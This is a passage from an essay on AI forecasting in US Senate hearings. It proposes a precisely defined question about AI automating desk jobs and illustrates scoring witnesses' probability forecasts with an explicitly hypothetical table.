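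It is too soon to judge the 2024 witnesses in the same way, since their three years are not up. But Saunders chose his evidence well. He based his short timeline on a model's leap in performance in a programming contest, and AI later improved at programming faster than even the AI Futures Project expected.

### A question Congress could have checked

Blumenthal asked the 2024 witnesses when AI would be as smart as people. He could have asked for something like this instead:

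> What is the probability that, by each date below, a company will sell an AI system that can do a week's assigned work without help in at least half of 100 desk jobs chosen in advance from a federal list of occupations? Independent judges who do not know whether a person or a machine did the work must rate it at least as good as an experienced professional's. The system must cost no more than five times what the professional earns.

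This falls slightly short of AGI because it leaves out physical work, but it is close enough to matter to legislators, and everyone would know what counted. Human judges are also better than a fixed set of test questions, which may soon become too easy for AI. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

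Asking witnesses about several dates gives a fuller picture than asking for one. Suppose two witnesses had given the made-up figures below in September 2024, and the event happened in 2028.

| By September of | Witness A | A's score | Witness B | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5% | 0.0025 | 0% | 0 |
| 2027 | 15% | 0.0225 | 1% | 0.0001 |
| 2029 | 35% | 0.4225 | 5% | 0.9025 |
| 2034 | 65% | 0.1225 | 20% | 0.64 |
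| Average | | 0.14 | | 0.39 |

Witness B would look slightly better until 2028 and much worse afterward. The four answers overlap, so they are not four separate tests of a witness, but the early dates would give Congress some feedback within two years. A senator could also see from the spread of answers that Witness A thinks AGI-like systems are more likely than not within ten years but unlikely within three, which "plausible" or "on the horizon" would not convey.

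Amodei's forecast depended on safeguards, so senators could have asked instead for the probability that a model would meet a danger standard written in advance when independent experts tested it before its developer added any protections. The details could have stayed secret, with only the probability and the result made public. To check Toner's account, senators could have asked each lab to let an outside group survey its technical staff anonymously and publish the share who expected AGI within three, ten and twenty years.

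None of this would have taken time from the hearings. After the May 2023 session, Durbin, Blumenthal, Kennedy and Thom Tillis all sent Altman written questions, and the committee printed his answers. The committee could have sent the same witnesses the same one-page table of probabilities to fill in every year. Changes in their answers would have shown senators that expectations were shifting well before anyone could tell who was right.
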